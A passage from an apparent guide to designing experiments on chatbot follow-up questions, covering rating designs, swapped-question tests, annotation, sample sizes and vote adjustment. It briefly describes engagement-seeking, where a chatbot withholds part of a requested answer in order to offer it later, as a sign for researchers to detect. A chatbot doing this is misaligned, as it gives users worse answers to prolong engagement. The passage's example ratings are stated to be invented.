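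However, an offer to do more can save users from reading things they didn't ask for. Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues found that chatbots often give far more than the user requested. A chatbot that answers briefly and then offers a checklist lets the user choose, which seems more considerate than attaching the checklist to every answer. Users can also learn from the offer about something they didn't know the chatbot could do. They can easily ignore it, as most people did with the questions in the long health answers that Sayres and colleagues tested.

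The wording of one offer usually isn't enough to tell whether it is useful or engagement-seeking, but the pattern over many conversations can help. An offer is more likely to be useful if it names a specific next step that suits the request, if users who accept it go on to use the result, and if the offers stop once the user says they are finished. Asking "Would you like to know more?" after every reply is much harder to justify. The clearest sign of engagement-seeking would be a chatbot that holds back part of what the user asked for so that it can offer it later. For example, if someone asks how to make an omelet, listing only the ingredients and then asking whether they would like the method makes the answer worse.

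## Designing a test that separates the question from the quality of the reply

Most experiments on chatbots' questions changed something else at the same time. The Google health chatbot that asked more questions also had a different layout, and the assistant in the smart lock experiment made more suitable recommendations to the people it had questioned. A developer who controls what the chatbot writes can vary the question and the quality of the reply independently. It makes sense to start with single replies, which are easy to write and rate, and then use whole conversations to test what single replies can't show.

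### Cross the question with the fit of the reply

The test can start with four versions of each reply, so that replies that fit what the user said and replies that don't each appear with and without a question. For example, the user might be learning the cello and able to practice only after ten at night, when their children are asleep.

| | Ends with a question | Ends with a statement |
|---|---|---|
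| Fits | A rubber mute will keep the sound down while the children sleep. What piece are you learning first? | A rubber mute will keep the sound down while the children sleep. The first few weeks are hardest. |
| Doesn't fit | Try to practice in the early afternoon, when you have most energy. What piece are you learning first? | Try to practice in the early afternoon, when you have most energy. The first few weeks are hardest. |

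All four replies are 18 words long. Deleting the question would have made the reply shorter, and people tend to rate longer replies higher. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, analyzed ratings of 29,347 chatbot replies. Of the 12 features they measured, length had the strongest association with how people rated different replies to the same message.

Both rows use the same question, so the reply that doesn't fit isn't also given a worse question. The closing statement should vary across messages, or the result could depend on one dull sentence.

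A result from a single message about learning the cello might not hold for other topics. Bharadwaj and colleagues tested each feature on 100 messages, which is a reasonable number here too. A language model can write the versions if it rewrites all four, just as Bharadwaj's team had both replies in each pair rewritten. Each rater should see only one version of a reply, because seeing two would reveal the purpose of the test.

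Suppose the average ratings out of 5 came out as follows. These numbers are invented.

| | With a question | Without a question | Gain from the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitting reply | 4.2 | 3.9 | 0.3 |
| Unfitting reply | 3.3 | 2.6 | 0.7 |
| Gain from fitting | 0.9 | 1.3 | |

The question adds 0.3 points to good replies and 0.7 to bad ones, so it narrows the gap between them from 1.3 points to 0.9 and partly hides poor fit. A chatbot that never asked questions and always gave fitting replies would have an average rating of 3.9. A chatbot that always asked questions would have the same average rating even if a third of its replies missed the point, since two thirds of 4.2 plus one third of 3.3 is 3.9.

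A test that used only fitting replies would have shown the gain of 0.3 but not this problem. See and colleagues varied their chatbot's question rate and its use of specific words separately. They lacked the time and money to test a version that controlled both, so their experiment can't show whether questions help a vague chatbot more than a specific one.

Before collecting ratings, the developer should have people other than the raters judge only whether each reply fits the message. If they can't tell the fitting replies from the unfitting ones, the test won't work. The same people can say whether one version sounds friendlier before its last sentence, which would mean the rewriting had changed the tone.

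The top of the scale can also distort the result. If many raters already give the fitting reply a 5 without a question, they can't go higher with one, and the question will seem to help good replies less. The developer should check how many raters gave the top score, and could have another group choose between two replies instead of using a scale.

Raters who read someone else's message are observers. To get participants' ratings as well, the developer can have people send their own messages and have the model reply with one of the four versions, chosen at random. Coders then have to check which replies actually fitted.

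The test needs about 800 ratings, as explained below. If each takes a minute, the work would take about 13 hours and cost about $270 at $20 an hour. Finch, Finch and Choi (2022) aimed to pay their annotators that rate in *Don't Forget Your ABC's*, a comparison of ways to evaluate chatbots.

### Swap in a question from another conversation

The question about the cello piece makes sense in all four replies. To test whether a question's content matters to users, the developer can replace some of the chatbot's questions with ones it asked other people. A third group of users should get a statement instead of a question. If users find the chatbot more attentive with a swapped question than with a statement, they are giving it credit for asking a question, regardless of the content.

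People are bad at noticing this kind of mix-up. In *Do We Notice when Communication Goes Awry?* (Galantucci and Roberts, 2014), pairs of students chatted by instant message for 15 minutes about a cartoon. Four times, the software secretly connected each student for 30 seconds to someone from another pair, who was discussing a different cartoon. Afterwards, the students said whether they thought some messages had come from another person, and won $3 if they were right.

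In the first study, where partners looked for differences between their copies of the cartoon, 8 of 19 students did not notice the switches. In the second, where they discussed which famous person in the cartoon they would like to spend a day with, 5 of 15 missed them. The researchers had described such a switch to 20 other students and professors, and all of them expected the person to notice.

Even these figures may overstate how many students noticed. The researchers also ran chats without any switches, and 6 of 20 students in those chats said there had been some. A developer therefore needs a group with unaltered conversations, to see how often users report a strange question when the chatbot hasn't asked one.

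Four judges who read the transcripts did much better, misclassifying only 5 of 40 altered chats. They knew what to look for, had no time limit, and didn't have to keep a conversation going. A swapped question that users accept may therefore look absurd to observers, so the developer should test it with both groups. The studies were small, and the conversations were between people, who may treat a partner's stray message differently from a chatbot's. The studies are therefore more useful for designing the procedure than for predicting how many chatbot users will notice a swap.

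The replacement question should come from the same point in another conversation and be about as long as the original. Someone has to check that it doesn't fit the new conversation, because a question like "How did that go?" fits almost anywhere. Galantucci and Roberts made a similar check by looking for sudden references to people who weren't in the students' cartoon. The chatbot's record of the conversation must also contain the replacement question, or the chatbot will misread the user's answer and spoil the rest of the chat.

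Ratings of attentiveness are more informative here than ratings of enjoyment, because a user may enjoy an unrelated question. The developer should leave out conversations about grief or illness, where a random question could hurt someone, and explain the swaps to participants afterwards.

The replacement questions already exist, so the main cost is recruiting more users. Conversations in the study by Finch and colleagues took about eight minutes. At $20 an hour, each conversation would cost about $2.70, and an extra group of 175 people would cost about $470.

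### Ask, then ignore the answer

In the smart lock experiment, people's average rating of how well understood they felt was 5.4 out of 7 when the assistant asked questions and 4.9 when it didn't. The experiment couldn't show whether the difference came from being asked questions or from the assistant using the answers. To test this, a third group could answer the same questions and then get a recommendation written without their answers. The developer would only have to delete the answers before the model writes the recommendation.

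If that group also gave about 5.4, being asked would account for the whole gain. If it gave 4.9, the gain would come from using the answers. A score below 4.9 would mean that people dislike being asked and then ignored. That would be reassuring about the ratings, because it would show that people notice when a chatbot doesn't use their answer.

The recommendation should be chosen without using the user's answer, rather than chosen to contradict it. If the question offers two options, a recommendation chosen without using the answer will still match it about half the time. One that always contradicted the answer would do worse, making the comparison unfair.

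A fourth group lets researchers test whether being asked helps when the recommendation is equally suitable. These users state their preferences on a form a day earlier, and the assistant uses them without asking. If they feel as well understood as people who answered questions in the chat, asking helps only by giving the assistant information.

This test fails if the assistant would recommend the same lock whatever the user said, because ignoring the answer then changes nothing and the groups will give similar ratings for that reason alone. The developer should first run each request with different answers and keep only the questions whose answers change the recommendation.

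In an earlier study, *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji had crowdworkers, experts and language models judge deliberately flawed answers. But a chatbot that ignores a user's answer about a peanut allergy could injure someone, so the test should use low-stakes choices or invented scenarios. Each extra group costs as much as an original one, plus a little programming.

### Vary the question rate over many turns

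Single replies can't show when questions become tiresome, because that depends on how many the user has already answered. See's team varied the question rate over only six turns. Finch's team had students exchange at least 30 messages with each chatbot, counting both sides. A developer could use conversations at least that long and randomly assign each user to a chatbot that asks questions in 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of its replies.

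One way to set the question rate is to let the model draft a reply and then have it add or remove a question while keeping the length the same. The developer should count the questions users actually received. The mix of question types should also stay the same across rates, because otherwise the highest rate may just mean more closing offers.

Users can rate the conversation after five replies, after ten and at the end. If they like constant questions at first and tire of them later, a single rating at the end would hide the change.

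Instead of comparing the rates two at a time, it is better to fit one curve to all the ratings:

rating = a + bq + cq²

Here q is the question rate, from 0 to 1, and a, b and c are estimated from the data. If c is negative, the curve peaks where q = −b / (2c). If the data are also compatible with a c of zero, they don't show that a rate between 0 and 1 is best. The developer should then not report the rate with the highest of the five averages as the optimum.

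People who hate the questions may leave early, which would make the ratings of those who stay too favorable. The developer should ask for a rating from everyone who leaves and compare how many people leave at each question rate. If many more leave at 100% than at 25%, that difference may be more informative than the ratings.

With 175 people at each rate, the test needs 875 conversations. At the pace and hourly pay in the study by Finch and colleagues, these conversations would cost about $2,360. A companion chatbot needs a longer and more expensive test.

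### Measure more than liking

Each test should include at least one outcome that can't improve merely because users enjoyed being asked questions. For practical tasks, the developer can list the requirements in advance and check whether the result meets them. To see whether users still catch errors, the developer should plant faults in some of the chatbot's recommendations, as in the smart lock experiment. The tasks also need to be hard enough that some people fail, or the developer can't detect improvement.

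The developer should also find out whether users wanted the question. Asking people how much they generally like chatbots to ask questions may not reveal this. Chen and colleagues used data from people who, before chatting, had rated the importance of seven qualities, such as creativity and factuality. On average, these stated priorities did not clearly predict how much weight people gave to the measurable features meant to represent those qualities.

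Specific requests were more informative, since people who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave less weight to length when they rated later ones. This result concerns length, but it is a good reason to ask users about a particular question from the chatbot, for instance with "Would you rather the chatbot had answered without asking which sport you meant?" A button for skipping the question would also show whether users skip it when they can.

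Complaints are also easy to miss. Chen and colleagues used a program to find requests for shorter or longer answers in people's comments. An independent coder's check suggested that the program caught only about a fifth of them, because many people ask indirectly. A developer who searches comments for "too many questions" will probably also miss most of the users who are unhappy with the questions.

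### Label what the chatbot did

Ratings show how people felt about a conversation, so someone also has to record what the chatbot did. Finch and colleagues developed a method for this, ABC-Eval, in which annotators mark whether each of the chatbot's replies shows any of 16 behaviors. Four are especially relevant to questions: ignoring what the user just said, bringing in something irrelevant, following up on the previous message, and introducing a new topic.

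The follow-up label covers statements as well as questions, so the developer needs a separate label for whether a reply contains a question. The developer can then check whether the chatbot's questions appear mainly in replies that ignored the user.

Finch and colleagues tried the method on 400 conversations with four chatbots, and a second annotator labeled 100 of them. Annotators generally agreed more on these yes-or-no labels than on ratings from 1 to 5. The researchers also used 32 conversations per chatbot to check how well each measure distinguished the chatbots. The follow-up label differed significantly in five of the six possible pairs of chatbots, while annotators' overall quality rating of each conversation differed significantly in only one.

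But following up was not among the behaviors listed as closely related to the quality ratings given by the people who had chatted. The list included ignoring the user, irrelevant remarks, self-contradiction, and both good and bad responses to emotion. How often a chatbot follows up can therefore clearly distinguish it from another chatbot without showing which one is better.

The annotators needed training. In the first pilot, they had to track many labels at once and agreed poorly (Krippendorff's alpha of .18). When the researchers split the work into smaller tasks, agreement among graduate-level annotators rose from .39 to .50. They later added three practice conversations with explanations of the correct labels. Most workers from Amazon's crowdsourcing site did not pass, and the researchers eventually used a specialist annotation company. If annotators still disagree after practice, the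 developer should rewrite the definitions before paying for more labels.

Applying the final set of labels took about 15 minutes per conversation, compared with less than 3 minutes for eight overall ratings. A developer mainly interested in questions can save money by using only some of the labels. The task with the four labels above paid $1.87 per conversation, so labeling 100 conversations from each of two versions would cost $374. Finch's chatbots ignored the user in about 10% of their replies. If a newer model rarely does so, finding a difference between versions will take more conversations.

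A language model may be able to do some of this labeling more cheaply, once the developer has checked its labels against people's. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Automated Dialogue Analysis* (2023) uses 1,634 of the labeled replies to test how well models detect the same behaviors.

### Plan the sample

The number of people a test needs depends on the smallest difference worth detecting. For two equally large groups, the usual approximation is

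n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

where n is the number of people in each group and d is the difference divided by the usual spread in ratings (the standard deviation). The 1.96 comes from the conventional 5% threshold for significance. The 0.84 gives the test 80% power, which means that it would detect a real difference of size d four times out of five.

| Difference to detect (d) | People per group |
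|---|---|
| 0.2 | 392 |
| 0.3 | 175 |
| 0.4 | 98 |
| 0.5 | 63 |

A d of 0.3 is a sensible starting point because the two experiments in which strangers had question quotas found effects of 0.35 and 0.27. The effect for a chatbot could easily be smaller, and detecting an effect half the size requires a sample four times as large.

Small samples explain much of the uncertainty about the best question rate. See's team had about 100 raters per setting but would have needed about 240 to reliably detect the widest gap in engagingness between its question settings. Finch and colleagues point out the same limitation in their own study, where 100 conversations per chatbot gave 80% power only for effects of d = 0.4 or larger.

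Testing whether a question hides poor fit takes more people, because the developer has to compare two gains instead of two averages. In the invented example, the question raised ratings by 0.7 points for poorly fitting replies and 0.3 for fitting ones. If ratings typically vary by 1 point, detecting that 0.4-point difference takes about 196 people for each of the four versions, or 784 in total. That is also enough to detect the 0.3-point gain.

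If twenty people each give ten ratings, the analysis has to account for who gave each rating and can't treat them as coming from 200 people, because someone who loves questions will tend to love them all ten times. But learning what individual users want requires many ratings from each. Chen and colleagues had a median of six conversations per person, and found that this was too few to estimate well how much each person cared about particular features.

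The developer should fix the sample size and the main comparison before starting. Someone who checks the results every day and stops when they become significant is more likely to find differences that aren't there. If the budget covers only 50 people in each of five groups, it is better to test fewer versions with more people per group, because groups of 50 are too small for the comparison.

### Adjust pairwise votes for questions

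Developers often have a large collection of votes between two versions before they start to worry about questions. They can adjust those votes by adding a term for questions to the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(s_A − s_B + γx)))

Here s_A and s_B are the strengths of the two versions. The variable x is 1 if only A's reply contains a question, −1 if only B's does, and 0 if both or neither do. The analysis estimates γ, the advantage that goes with having the only question. The votes in another invented example are as follows.

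| Which reply has a question? | A's win rate |
|---|---|
| Only A's | 60% |
| Both or neither | 53% |
| Only B's | 45% |

A win rate of 60% corresponds to a total advantage of ln(0.60 / 0.40), or about 0.41. About 0.30 of that comes from the question (γ, as estimated from these votes). Without it, A's advantage is about 0.11, which corresponds to a win rate of 53%.

The adjustment works only if the votes include different combinations of replies with and without questions. If A always asks a question and B never does, x is 1 every time, and no calculation can separate the effect of the question from everything else that differs between the versions. Movva and colleagues make the related point that votes can't measure a preference for a feature unless it varies between the two replies.

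Public rankings of chatbots already make similar adjustments for style. In *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena* (Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang), the team behind LMArena, also known as Chatbot Arena, adjusted its ranking for the length of replies and their use of headings, bold text and lists. Length had the largest effect. After the adjustment, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models of the time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose. Arena's *sentiment control* later adjusted for the emotional tone of replies, and Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes a ranking that also adjusts for loading time.

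Questions may not win votes. *Feedback Forensics* (Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to mark which reply in each pair showed more of various traits, across 10,000 Chatbot Arena conversations. Ending with a follow-up question was among the five traits that voters favored least, though the association was tiny, at −0.03 on a scale from −1 to 1, compared with 0.16 for being more verbose. If questions lose votes, γ is negative and the adjustment raises the score of the version that asks more. For example, if γ were −0.2, a version that wins 47% of votes when only it asks would have an adjusted win rate of 52%.

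A more serious problem is that the adjustment can remove credit the chatbot deserves. If A asks which sport the user means and people vote for it because the question was useful, γ includes some of that benefit. Li and colleagues describe the same problem with length, because explaining the steps of a solution makes an answer both longer and better. They say their analysis is observational and that measuring the effect of style requires randomized trials.

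The developer can reduce the problem by using separate terms for follow-up questions, topic-switching questions, clarifying questions and closing offers. Someone then has to label the questions, and each type has to appear in enough votes to estimate its effect. Even then, an adjusted win rate of 53% is an estimate of how A would do without an advantage from questions. If A's questions helped people, the original 60% may be the fairer figure, so the developer should report both.

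Close results should also be checked to see whether they depend on a few votes. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) found in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* that removing a very small share of the votes could change which chatbots ranked highest under the Bradley–Terry model. If A's adjusted lead disappears when the developer removes a few of the votes that favor it most, the developer can't tell from the votes which version is better.

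When the votes already exist, an analyst can make the adjustment in little more than an afternoon, and Li and colleagues have published their code. Collecting new votes is more expensive. Reliably distinguishing a true win rate of 60% from an even split takes about 195 independent votes, and distinguishing 55% takes about 780.
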